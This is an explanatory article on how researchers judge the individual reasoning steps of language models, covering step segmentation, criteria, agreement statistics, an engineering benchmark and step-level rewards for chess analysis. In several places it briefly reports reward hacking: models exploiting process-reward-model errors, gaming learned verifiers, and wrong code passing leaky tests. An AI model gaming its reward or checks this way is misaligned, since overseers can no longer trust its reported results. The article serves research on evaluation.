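# Which reasoning steps can be checked against a known answer and which need judgement

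## What a reasoning step is and what can make it correct

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer it. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers grade this writing, distinguishes the query, the reasoning trace and the answer. The trace consists of steps. A step is one unit of a written solution, or of a run by a model that uses tools, that is judged separately.

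Verdicts matter most in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, describes training with this kind of reward. On mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the stored answer. On programming problems, a compiler ran the code against prepared tests. The only other reward was for laying out the response correctly, so the reasoning could take any form. With these rewards, the first version of the model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for strong school students.

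A step reward depends on how individual steps are judged. Rewarding steps is useful because a right answer can come from bad reasoning, a wrong one can come from a single slip at the end of good work, and one score at the end doesn't show which part to change. The scorer is usually a process reward model (PRM), which reads the problem and the steps so far and scores each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits this denser feedback with faster and more stable learning. DeepSeek's researchers tried PRMs and gave them up. They found it hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning and to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, since labels from models may be poor and labels from people do not scale. They also held that a model in training will learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. They added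 that their failure did not prove the approach unworkable. Still, anyone who wants to reward steps first has to define them and find a way to judge them.

### Where a step begins and ends

In the Game of 24, a puzzle that Lee and Hockenmaier use as an example, the player makes 24 from four given numbers using ordinary arithmetic. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, a model might write, "Add 5 and 7 to get 12, then take away 6, which leaves 6. Multiply by 4 to get 24." This solution has one step if a step is a paragraph, two if it is a sentence, and three if it is an operation.

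Suppose the solution is written with an error: "Add 5 and 7 to get 13, then take away 6, which leaves 7." Someone who grades by sentence finds one flawed step. Someone who grades by operation finds a flawed step (5 + 7 = 13) followed by a sound one, because 13 − 6 is 7. Someone who grades by paragraph gives a single verdict on the entire solution, which is close to an outcome reward.

Most researchers split reasoning into steps at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). This is easy to do, but it makes the size of a step depend on the model's layout habits, which Lee and Hockenmaier trace to the format of its training data. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), splitting 100 traces into sentences instead of paragraphs raised the average number of units from 111.7 to 182.3. Blank lines aren't arbitrary, though, since 82.2% of paragraphs in that paper's full set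 of traces held exactly one kind of mental process. The rule can also fail completely. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), the prompt told models to put each step on its own line, but the program split the text at blank lines, so a solution that followed the instructions exactly was counted as one step.

The alternative is to divide the reasoning by meaning. *AbductionBench* (2026) keeps a model's own numbering if there is any and otherwise counts each inferential move as one step. *StepWiser* (2025) divides it into chunks that each serve a single objective, such as setting up an equation or carrying out a self-contained calculation. Both definitions are closer to what people mean by a step, but a person or a model has to apply them. *Reasoning Jury* considered using a strong language model for this but decided against it, because the divisions changed from one sample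 to the next and the model might alter the text.

There is no agreed definition of a reasoning step. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACES* that definitions vary with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research. An error rate per step therefore means little unless the reader knows how the reasoning was divided into steps, and rates from different studies may not be comparable.

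### What a verdict can be about

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria used to judge whether a reasoning step is correct into four types. A step is valid if it follows from earlier steps without error. It is coherent if those earlier steps supplied what it needs, so "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing earlier supplied the 42. It is grounded if it is true to the material in the query, and for many tasks one would also require it to be true about the world. It has utility if it helps to reach the right answer.

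Coherence is the most subjective of these, since people differ over how much a writer may leave out, and we can treat it as part of whether a step follows. That leaves three questions about a step: whether it follows, whether it is true, and whether it helps.

The same wrong step can be ungrounded or invalid, depending on what it contradicts. Suppose a model states that Einstein died in 1965. If the query includes a document with the correct year, 1955, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid.

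A step can be valid without being useful. Opening the earlier puzzle with 4 × 5 = 20 is valid because the arithmetic is right and both numbers were available. But it leaves 20, 6 and 7, which cannot make 24 by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A grader checking validity would therefore be right to pass the step, and one checking utility would be right to fail it.

A solution can also contain invalid reasoning and still reach the right answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark of olympiad-level problems on which this was true of 51.8% of the solutions with a right answer. They also compare PRMs built on the same base model and report that those trained on utility labels were significantly worse at finding invalid steps than those trained on validity labels. So a PRM learns to judge whichever property its labels recorded.

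Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, tested whether the other criteria add information beyond correctness. They had mathematics teaching experts label every step of model-written solutions for coherence and for relevance, meaning whether the step addresses a necessary part of the problem. Among school-level solutions with at least one invalid step, those that stayed relevant and coherent throughout still reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. The sample had only about fifty flawed solutions, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but it is plausible that a mistake within a sensible plan does less harm than a plan that no longer addresses the problem. For this reason, some graders now score the criteria separately. The rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) rates faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality,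 each from 1 to 5.

Utility is harder to judge in the long traces that current reasoning models write. Belkhiter and colleagues found that, in solutions that ended correctly, models had on average reached the answer within the first third of their steps. Much of the rest was checking, and it is unclear whether those steps helped. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a wrong step the model later retracts will score badly on both validity and utility, although catching one's own error is good reasoning.

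### Where a verdict comes from

Verdicts on steps come from four sources. Any of them can produce a false pass, where the check accepts a flawed step, or a false flag, where it rejects a sound one.

A reference trace is a stored solution with known intermediate results, which the grader compares with the model's steps. If the stored solution to the puzzle is 5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24, the grader can catch an error at any step immediately. But a model could also correctly solve the puzzle with 7 − 6 = 1, 1 + 5 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24, and a literal comparison would wrongly flag its first step. Reference traces suit problems where every correct solution must go through the same intermediate values.

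An executable check is a program that decides whether a step is correct by calculation, rule lookup, a solver or a proof checker. A calculator can check 5 + 7 = 13, and a short search through all combinations can show whether 4 × 5 = 20 is a dead end. Running the program takes no judgement, but people wrote it, and it can cover less than they intended. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a model trained on programming tasks with automatic tests as the reward. Of the attempts that earned the reward, 8.82% failed a stricter set of tests. An audit confirmed that close to half of these were false passes, wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. The rest were less clear, and some were false flags, where a defective test in the stricter set had rejected adequate code.

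To give a step a rollout label, a model writes many continuations from that step. The label is the share of them that reach the known final answer. If six of eight continuations from 5 + 7 = 12 succeed, the step scores 0.75. The label measures only utility, and it requires the final answer but no stored solution or human reader. It also depends on the sampling model, since a weak model may fail even from a sound position. And it credits a step when a continuation reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

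Strong models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested two OpenAI models on 32 questions and found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5-thinking's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. A weaker model's right answers to these questions had all involved flawed reasoning, so the rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

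A judged label records whether a person or model that read the step found it acceptable. People supplied the labels for PRM800K, a set of graded solutions. A learned judge is a model trained or prompted to make these judgements, and a PRM is one kind. Judged labels can address any of the three questions, including those nobody can write a program to answer, but they include the judge's errors.

These sources don't divide neatly into objective and subjective, because the criterion for a step can be fixed in advance while applying it still takes judgement. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, checked some answers by asking a language model whether they matched a stored one. The right answer was fixed before the attempt began, but deciding whether the two matched took judgement. That judgement is fairly safe when the answer is a phrase or a sentence.

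A less safe example comes from *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research. The survey classified these systems using a written codebook, and a second coder repeated the work on ten of them. The two coders agreed 90% of the time on which materials a system's developers had released, but only 50% on how autonomous it was and 60% on how it checked that its ideas were new. The second coder read only abstracts, which will have lowered the figures. But all three entries followed the same fixed codebook and differed in how much judgement they required. When a mechanical rule is applied to entries that depend on judgement, their errors carry through to the result.

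The same survey ranks verification signals in eight tiers, by whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for a system to pass without being right.

| Tier | What does the checking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal verifier, such as a proof assistant | Theorem proving |
| II | Executable tests | Coding agents |
| III | Physical instrument or simulator | Automated laboratories |
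| IV | Citations and sources | Literature synthesis |
| V | Proxy rewards and learned verifiers | Systems that optimise an internal metric |
| VI | Human experts | Human–AI collaboration |
| VII | Weak signals, such as agreement between agents | Multi-agent systems |
| VIII | A model's own judgement | Language model as judge |

A step that a program has executed belongs in Tier II, and a step that a PRM has scored belongs in Tier V. The top of the ranking is hard to dispute, but placing Tier V above Tier VI is less convincing. If a PRM has learned from expert labels, it is difficult to see why its scores should be more reliable than the experts' judgements, and Ding and colleagues themselves stress that systems can game a learned verifier.

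Their point that tiers apply to single claims and never to whole systems is more useful than the exact order. An agent that designs computer chips may reach Tier II for a circuit that passes hidden tests and Tier VIII for a layout that another model only reviewed. People then tend to trust the untested part because the other part was tested.

### Measuring agreement between judges

When there is no stored answer to compare with, the usual evidence for a judged label is that two judges agree. Raw agreement flatters them. Suppose two raters read 100 steps, agree on 90 of them, and each call 90 correct. If they had handed out verdicts at random at those rates, both would have said "correct" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the steps and "flawed" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance alone gives agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures what is left:

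κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Of the 100 steps, both raters pass 85, both flag 5, and they split on the other 10. They agree on 90% of the steps overall, but each rater flags only half of the steps that the other flags, and flagged steps are what a grader is there to find. A rater who passed everything would also agree with either of them 90% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

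Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the gap between raw agreement and kappa for 21 language models that act as judges. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, raw agreement was about 85% and kappa was about 0.48. Some of that gap may arise because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people had called a tie. The judges' results varied far more on JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively right choice. Claude Opus 4.6 had a raw agreement of 95.6% and a kappa of 0.875, while Llama 3.3 70B had a raw agreement of 66.4% and a kappa of 0.283.

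When nearly all verdicts are the same, kappa can be low even if raters usually agree. If the two raters above had each flagged ten steps but never the same ones, they would agree on 80% of steps and have a kappa of −0.11. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of how to extract legal reasoning from court decisions, reports almost the same figures for one of its rating scales, with 78.6% agreement and a weighted kappa of −0.11. No two ratings on that scale differed by more than one point, but one rating was so common that a few small disagreements pushed kappa below zero. When labels are this lopsided, a low kappa can mean either that the judges cannot tell good work from bad or that the sample contained too little bad work to find out, and one has to look at the underlying counts to tell which.

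A high agreement figure also doesn't show that the judges are right. Norman and colleagues found that one model, Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly the same verdicts every time they repeated the test, with a reliability above 0.95. But its choices between the two answers also leaned 19 percentage points away from an even split, depending on which answer came first. Two judges that share such a bias will agree very well.

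## Engineering calculations with every intermediate value computed in advance

Textbook engineering problems suit reference traces well because they usually ask for a number, the formulas that lead to it are standard, and each intermediate quantity has one right value. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such problems built from 150 templates, 30 each for chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short Python program that generates a problem and its worked solution from a single computation. Running each template 15 times gave 2,250 problems, and 11 language models attempted all of them.

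The models' final answers were right between 80.8% and 98.8% of the time, so final answers alone barely distinguish the better models. A correct answer can also follow from an incorrect derivation, as Wang, Guo and colleagues point out in *PRIME*. Some of these errors can be found by comparing the steps with stored intermediate values, which doesn't require anyone's judgement.

### From sampled numbers to a reference trace

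Gull and colleagues illustrate their method with a continuous stirred-tank reactor, a vessel in which a chemical reacts while liquid flows steadily through. The problem is to find how large the vessel must be. According to the University of Michigan's *Chapter 1*, a teaching page on reactor design, the volume depends on how fast the chemical enters, how fast it leaves and how fast it reacts. In LearnChemE's *Isothermal Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor (CSTRs)*, another teaching page, the balance is

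F_A0 − F_A − k·C_A^n·V = 0

F_A0 and F_A are the flows of the chemical into and out of the tank, C_A is its concentration in the tank, k and n describe the speed of the reaction, and V is the tank's volume. The inflow minus the outflow minus the amount that reacts equals zero, so V = (F_A0 − F_A) / (k·C_A^n).

A template starts by sampling parameters from handbook data and physically sensible ranges. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that it draws a liquid flow of 12 litres per second, an inlet concentration of 0.45 mol/L, a rate constant k of 0.16 per second with n = 1, and a requirement that 75% of the chemical react. The program then works through the solution and keeps each result:

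| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of the chemical in | 12 × 0.45 | 5.4 mol/s |
| Flow of the chemical out | 5.4 × (1 − 0.75) | 1.35 mol/s |
| Concentration in the tank | 1.35 / 12 | 0.1125 mol/L |
| Reaction rate | 0.16 × 0.1125 | 0.018 mol/L per second |
| Volume | (5.4 − 1.35) / 0.018 | 225 L |

Finally, it writes a question and a solution using the numbers. The numbers in the two cannot be inconsistent because they come from the same variables, and each new run produces new numbers that no model can have memorised. In many templates, the sampled values also change which equation applies. Only 58 of the 150 templates use the same derivation for all fifteen of their problems.

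Gull and colleagues call the stored intermediate values "milestones". A milestone is a number rather than a passage of text, so checking for it doesn't require deciding where a step begins and ends. The reactor solution can be checked for 0.018 whether a model writes it in one paragraph or five lines.

### Checking the answer, the values and the arithmetic

A program looks at the final answer first. It finds the number the model gave, ŷ, and accepts it against the stored answer, y, if

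|c·ŷ − y| ≤ ε·|y|, or |c·ŷ − y| is at most one unit in the last printed digit of either number

The factor c allows for a change of unit, so 0.225 cubic metres would be accepted in place of 225 litres. Fitting the rule to experts' verdicts gave a tolerance ε of 0.15% on one half of the responses and 0.20% on the other. At 0.20%, a volume of 225.4 L passes. A volume of 226 L also passes because of the allowance for the last digit, but 230 L fails. An answer with several parts can earn half a mark.

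The program then searches the whole response for the milestones, in any order, and credits any number within 0.5% of one, again allowing for units. A model that rounds the concentration in the tank from 0.1125 to 0.11 gets no credit for that milestone, since 0.11 is 2.2% too low. A looser tolerance matches more numbers by accident. When Gull and colleagues compared a response's coverage of its own milestones with its coverage of those from sibling problems, the gap was 0.705 at a tolerance of 0.5% and only 0.568 at 2%. Some accidental matches remain. Across the eleven models, wrong answers matched 10% to 18% of the milestones of a problem they weren't answering.

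The program then checks the arithmetic. It recomputes every calculation in the response that it can parse, using the printed numbers, and flags the step if the printed result is not a correct rounding. For example, if the model writes 0.16 × 0.1125 = 0.01805, the milestone check accepts the result because it is within 0.5% of 0.018, but the arithmetic check flags it because the product to five decimal places is 0.01800. A plain percentage tolerance would be simpler but works badly here. With a tolerance of 1%, the check found 4% of the flawed steps inside correct answers, and only 17% of its flags were right.

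A language model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, judges the milestones that the search missed. Gull and colleagues chose it partly because it is from a different family than the models under test. It classifies each missed milestone as reached in another form, not needed by the response's method, or missing, and only the first earns credit. Between 11% and 24% of milestones needed this judgement, depending on the model under test. The judge also reads the steps that the arithmetic check did not flag and labels any errors it finds.

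For example, Qwen3-235B-2507 gave a wrong answer to a problem that asked for the viscosity of sulfur hexafluoride gas and had seven milestones. The search found one milestone, written in different units. Of the other six, the judge ruled two reached, two missing and two not needed, which gave a coverage of 3/7. The arithmetic check flagged a step where the model divided 2.1155 × 10⁻⁵ by 3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹ and wrote 6.762 × 10⁻⁵ instead of about 6.763 × 10¹³. The final answer was about three times too large and scored zero.

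### Agreement with the experts

To test the checks, Gull and colleagues collected 300 responses to 60 problems from five other models. Fifteen experts, three for each branch, labelled every step, milestone and final answer. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.966 on final answers, 0.880 on milestones and 0.781 on steps. The experts, too, agreed less when they had no stored value to compare with.

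The usual summary for milestones is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of credited milestones that the experts also credited) with recall (the share of the experts' credited milestones that the check found). The search alone scored 0.926, and the search plus the judge scored 0.958. These figures come from separate measurements, so the difference is not exactly the judge's contribution, but the improvement is in recall, which rose from 0.924 to 0.989 while precision stayed at 0.93. The search misses some values that a model expressed unusually, and the judge recovers most of them.

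These figures are probably a little too favourable, because Gull and colleagues chose most of the settings on the same 300 responses. They therefore also asked experts to check a sample of the judge's rulings on the eleven models in the main test. The experts confirmed 83 of 98 rulings of "reached" and 75 of 96 rulings of "missing". This agreement is clearly weaker than one would expect from the F1, although the judge rules only on the minority of milestones that the search could not settle.

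The arithmetic check did better on new material. Of the 189 flags on which an expert reached a decision, 171 marked real slips. A sound calculation may look wrong because the model carries more digits than it prints, but this explained only 12 of 3,077 flags on correct answers. The check flagged 23.2% of correct answers from the worst-affected model. Most of these slips probably matter little in themselves, since the final answers were still right.

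The program and the experts graded the final answer the same way (correct, partial or incorrect) for 93% of the 300 responses. When they disagreed on the main test, the program was sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient. The stored answer to one signal-processing problem was cos(15πn/8), and a model gave cos(πn/8). These are equal for whole numbers n, because 15π/8 is 2π − π/8, but the program compared the numbers inside the formulas and gave partial credit. In another case, it used the last-digit allowance to accept 3.44 minutes for a stored answer of 3.45. Both experts rejected 3.44 because the unrounded value was 3.4475.

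### Errors that leave the numbers intact

The automated checks all compare numbers, so they can catch a conceptual error only if it changes a number. The expert labels included almost no conceptual errors that left the numbers unchanged, since 175 of the 178 flawed steps behind correct answers were calculation slips. Gull and colleagues therefore created some by misstating one rule, criterion or formula in each of 60 clean responses, without changing any numbers.

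One of these concerned the hydraulic radius of a channel, which is the area of the flowing water divided by the length of the boundary it touches. The response had "R = A / P = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m", and the altered version had "R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m". Every milestone still matched, and the arithmetic and answer were still right.

The deterministic checks flagged none of the 60. Four learned judges, each shown the altered step, did better but not well:

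| Judge | Misstated rules caught | One-digit slips caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

None of the judges flagged an unaltered step, so they erred by being too lenient. Counting the steps they put in the category "other" raises the best result to 33 of 60.

In the hydraulic example, the numbers show that the response divided area by boundary length, so its misstatement of the formula is closer to a writing error than a misunderstanding. A model that applied the wrong formula would have got 1.157 and missed the milestone. The stored values therefore protect against conceptual errors that affect the calculation, but not against errors in the explanation, which matter if, for example, a student is going to learn from it.

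More worryingly, the arithmetic check and the judge's reading of the steps together found only 36% of the steps with ordinary mistakes in responses with correct answers, and about 70% of their flags there were right. The arithmetic check alone found 43% in the version used for the main test, so the combination may now do somewhat better. One reason they missed so many is that the program can only repeat calculations it can parse. In the nine-step sulfur hexafluoride response, it could parse three. The judge added little, and 7 of its 15 flags in responses with correct answers were right.

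Other learned judges also made many errors. Gull and colleagues tried a design that compares a response with the reference step by step and sends the mismatches to a panel of models. Excluding responses from Llama 3.1 70B, each judge on the panel accepted between 90% and 97% of the incorrect steps it ruled on. The best of three PRMs trained largely on mathematics was wrong in three of every four flags it raised inside correct answers.

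### Valid routes that bypass the reference

The reactor problem has a shortcut. Substituting the early lines of the solution into the last one gives

V = flow × conversion / (k × (1 − conversion)) = 12 × 0.75 / (0.16 × 0.25) = 225 L

A model that knows this formula can answer the question in one line. Its solution is sound, and arguably better than the reference, but it states only one of the five milestones.

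The same thing happened in the test itself. One problem was to find the vorticity, or local spin, at a point in a flowing liquid. The reference evaluated two derivatives there, −1.3 and 2.6, and subtracted the first from the second to get 3.9. One model simplified the algebra to 3x and put in x = 1.3. The judge correctly ruled that this method didn't need the two derivatives, but since only "reached" earns credit, the response scored 1/3 for coverage. In the sulfur hexafluoride problem, the two unneeded milestones appear to be values that the template used to find a constant the question supplies, so a flawless answer would normally cover five of the seven milestones.

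This was a much larger problem in an earlier version of the benchmark, EngChain, which matched each step of the response to a step of the reference. The matching rejected 4,118 steps by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o classed 74% of them as valid alternatives. That figure comes from a single model, and learned judges are evidently lenient, but even if the true share is much lower, many valid steps were rejected. Searching for values anywhere in the response prevents false rejections caused by order and layout, but not those that occur when a good solution never produces the value.

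The remainder is still large enough to distort comparisons between models. Counting only the milestones found by the search, Claude Sonnet 5 covered 90.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 86.1%. If we leave out the milestones that the judge ruled unnecessary and credit those it ruled reached, the figures become 98.4% and 98.2%. Most of the apparent difference in reasoning came from how closely each model followed the reference's route. Coverage can also rise without better answers. When Gull and colleagues added the governing equations to the questions, GPT-5.4 mini's coverage rose by 3.2 percentage points but its accuracy did not improve.

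Crediting milestones that the judge calls unnecessary would reduce false flags on shortcuts, but it would also let some false values pass. Gull and colleagues multiplied 88 milestone values by 1.37, so that the responses no longer contained them. The judge marked none of these false values as reached but marked 22 as not needed, so a quarter would have passed if "not needed" earned credit. The stricter rule avoids those false passes but wrongly flags some shortcuts. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a benchmark, but as a training reward the rule would teach models to write out the expected numbers whether or not they were useful.

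Larger engineering tasks allow more alternative solutions. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build and analyse models of structures, compares their work with strict reference models and stored numerical results. According to its documentation, one limit is that a reference may not cover every equivalent solution, including those that use alternative idealisations, meaning different ways to simplify a real structure for analysis. Choosing a simplification is a large part of the engineer's job, and nobody can list all the acceptable ones beforehand.

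### Certifying the reference trace

Python will multiply 0.16 by 0.1125 correctly every time, but running the code doesn't check whether the template's author picked the right formula. A wrong formula would spoil all fifteen problems from that template, and each question would still agree with its solution, so someone has to judge the templates.

Language models screened the templates first, reading each one's code and some sample problems and rating them for physical plausibility, mathematical correctness and clarity. In EngChain, the model reviewer flagged a template that wrongly set a signal-energy term to zero. Three experts from the relevant branch then reviewed every template that had passed. In the first round, they rejected 15 of 147 by majority. Without that review, the benchmark would have included about 225 problems that the experts thought unfit, with computed answers that made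 them look sound.

The experts agreed with each other 89% of the time on whether to approve a template, with a kappa of 0.589, or 0.914 on a statistic less sensitive to lopsided ratings. But agreement varied by branch. The civil and industrial engineers approved every template, while the chemical engineers agreed only 77% of the time.

Some answers were still open to dispute after certification. Three experts each read a sample of 137 responses that the final-answer check had marked wrong. In 7 of them, most of the experts found that the answer was correct or that the question allowed it.

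## Chess analysis scored against rules and an engine

Chess analysis is checked against two references, whereas one computation produced every reference value in the engineering problems. Whether a move captures a pawn follows from the rules, but how good the move is can usually only be estimated. The best estimates come from engines, programs that search through possible continuations. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the rules and an engine to reward the steps of a language model's chess analysis, without having a person or another language model read it. They call the method verifiable process supervision.

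### From an analysis to a reward

The model receives a position, writes an analysis and names the best move. A chess analysis can take any form, unlike a rating of bias in a medical trial, which has published rules to follow. Kim and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 analyses that they had generated from positions evaluated by Stockfish, a widely used open-source engine. Each analysis covers three candidate moves. For each move, it gives in set phrases what the move captures, whether it gives check, any forced mate, the likely continuation, the advantage in pawns and the chance of winning. This stage mainly teaches the model the format for its claims. Because the phrases are always the same, a simple parser can find each claim.

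Reinforcement learning on 50,000 puzzles followed, with the reward

R = R_form + R_acc + λ · Σ w_k · r_k

R_form rewards the correct layout, and R_acc scores the chosen move. Each r_k is a score from 0 to 1 for one type of claim, w_k is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Kim and colleagues set λ, which balances the move against the analysis, to 1. The seventh type of claim is consistency, which means the model should choose the candidate move it gave the highest chance of winning.

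Captures and checks score 1 or 0. A numerical claim at distance d from the reference scores 1 if d is at most δ, 0 if it is more than Δ, and in between

r = 1 − (d − δ) / (Δ − δ)

For the win rate, δ is 0.1 and Δ is 10 percentage points. For the advantage, they are 0.1 and 3 pawns. In the continuation, the four moves after the candidate are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and credit stops at the first mismatch. A missing claim scores 0.

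Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes: "Consider Bxd5. It captures the knight on d5 and does not give check. A natural continuation is exd5, Rxd5, Qe7. White is better by 1.50 pawns, with a win rate of 63.5%. The best move is Bxd5." The program would score it like this:

| Claim | Model | Reference | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Knight on d5 | Knight on d5 | 1 | 0.14 |
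| Check | No | No | 1 | 0.10 |
| Continuation | exd5, Rxd5, Qe7 | exd5, Rxd5, Qc7 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Advantage | 1.50 pawns | 2.00 pawns | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Win rate | 63.5% | 67.6% | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Consistency | Chooses Bxd5 | Rated Bxd5 highest | 1 | 0.10 |

Mate doesn't apply here, so it drops out. With equal weights the analysis would earn 0.86, and with the weights shown it earns 0.81.

The weights shift towards whatever the model gets wrong most. For each type of claim, the program keeps a running average μ_k of the scores, which it updates after every training step with the latest batch's mean, r̄_k:

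μ_k ← (1 − α) · μ_k + α · r̄_k

w_k = exp((1 − μ_k)/T) / Σ_j exp((1 − μ_j)/T)

Here α is 0.128, and the temperature T controls how sharply the weights differ. A floor of 0.05 stops any type of claim from dropping out. The weights in the table use T = 1 and running averages of 0.95 for checks and consistency, 0.60 for captures, 0.30 for the advantage, 0.20 for the win rate and 0.05 for continuations.

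With T = 1, the value Kim and colleagues list, no weight can be more than e (about 2.7) times another. But they report weights of 0.24 for continuations and 0.05 for checks, so the actual run seems to have shifted weight more sharply than T = 1 allows. Adaptive weights helped only modestly compared with fixed weights after the usual fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a million positions, the adaptive weights cut the average win-rate error from 21.97 to 18.66 percentage points.

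### What stands behind each claim

The rules determine whether a move is a capture or a check, so a program that has the position can tell with certainty. Testing for consistency takes no chess knowledge, since the program only compares parts of the analysis with each other. That makes the test easy to pass, and an analysis that considers a single move, like the one above, can't fail it.

The other references come from Stockfish, which Kim and colleagues ran to a search depth of 25 half-moves for training and 30 for testing. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the engine discards over 90% of moves, searches some of the rest further than the stated depth, and can miss short mates that an exhaustive search would find. Playing out the replies can confirm a forced mate that the engine finds, but a forced mate may still exist when it finds none.

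Fixing the depth makes the reference reproducible. If the limit is a time per move, the result depends on the computer's chip, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) points out. The answer can also change with the engine version. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) found Stockfish 11 and 12 to be 0.79 pawns apart on one position, enough to change the expected result of the game. Suppose they gave +0.50 and +1.29. A model that repeated one version's numbers would score only 0.76 for the advantage and 0.30 for the win rate if the other version supplied the reference. Evaluations from a single engine can also be inconsistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested Stockfish on changes such as mirroring the position and recorded cases where its evaluations did not agree.

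The win rate is less of a fact than it looks. Kim and colleagues calculated it from the engine's score with a formula from the chess website Lichess:

Win% = 50 + 50 · (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · cp)) − 1)

The Lichess formula converts an advantage in hundredths of a pawn (cp) into a chance of winning, which is 59% for an advantage of one pawn. Stockfish's scale treats a one-pawn advantage as a 50% chance of winning, with draws counted separately. That scale assumes Stockfish is playing itself, while Lichess fitted its formula to games between players rated around 2300. According to *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, the Lichess formula underestimates grandmasters' chances.

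The pawn scale has also changed. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) reproduces a note from Stockfish's developers that the score equivalent to a 50% chance of winning rose from 113 to 167 hundredths of a pawn between June 2020 and July 2022. The developers then tied the scale to that chance, and they still refit it. One refit, described in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), affected only the displayed scores. The Lichess formula starts from the displayed score, so a refit like this can change the "correct" win rate for a position even though the engine's play stays the same.

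Because the formula calculates the win rate from the advantage, a model that misjudges a position loses credit twice. The two figures should agree, but the sample analysis that Kim and colleagues print gives one line an advantage of 3.20 pawns and a win rate of 87.03%, while their formula gives 76.5% for that advantage. This may only be an error in the illustration.

Stockfish is still a good reference for the best move. It plays far better than any human, and in these puzzles any other move does serious damage, so its choice is probably almost always right. A win rate to within a tenth of a point is closer to a convention than to a fact. The continuation is the weakest reference, because a reply that is just as good as the engine's gets no credit. The adaptive weights make this worse, because the formula raises a claim's weight when its running average is low, whether the claim is hard or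 its reference is too narrow.

Moves can be checked with certainty in positions with few pieces. Tablebases store the exact result of every position with up to six pieces, and *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used them to label a move as an error only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Most positions have too many pieces to be checked this way.

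The reward for the move is also an estimate. It comes from a neural network with 270 million parameters that predicts the chance of winning after a move, so the method uses a learned judge for the move but not for the analysis.

### Better moves with worse explanations

Kim and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on held-out puzzles. The positions had 27 legal moves on average.

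| Measure | Fine-tuning only | With outcome reward | With step rewards too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found | 0.212 | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| Win-rate error | 0.310 | 0.452 | 0.218 |
| Consistency | 0.961 | 0.721 | 0.978 |
| Captures described correctly | 0.399 | 0.215 | 0.615 |
| Checks identified | 0.651 | 0.936 | 0.988 |
| Continuation matches engine | 0.323 | 0.183 | 0.376 |
| Different moves analysed | 2.19 | 1.65 | 3.10 |

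The outcome reward more than doubled the share of best moves, but the analysis got worse, except for the checks. In over a quarter of positions, the model did not choose the move it had rated highest. Adding step rewards fixed the analysis without making the moves worse.

The rise in win-rate error is hard to interpret because the evaluation counts a missing win rate as an error of 100 percentage points. If the model's stated win rates had stayed as accurate as before, omitting them for about one move in five would explain the entire rise. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the error reached the maximum of 1.0 after outcome-only training and consistency fell to zero, which suggests that the model had stopped giving win rates. The reward gave no credit for them. Leaving them out makes the analysis less useful to readers, but it is weaker evidence that the model became worse at judging positions.

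The model's win-rate estimates were still inaccurate with step rewards. They were off by an average of 22 points, more than twice the error at which the reward falls to zero. The training score for continuations never reached 0.05. A consistency of 0.978 means that the model nearly always picks the move it rates highest, even though its ratings are often far off.

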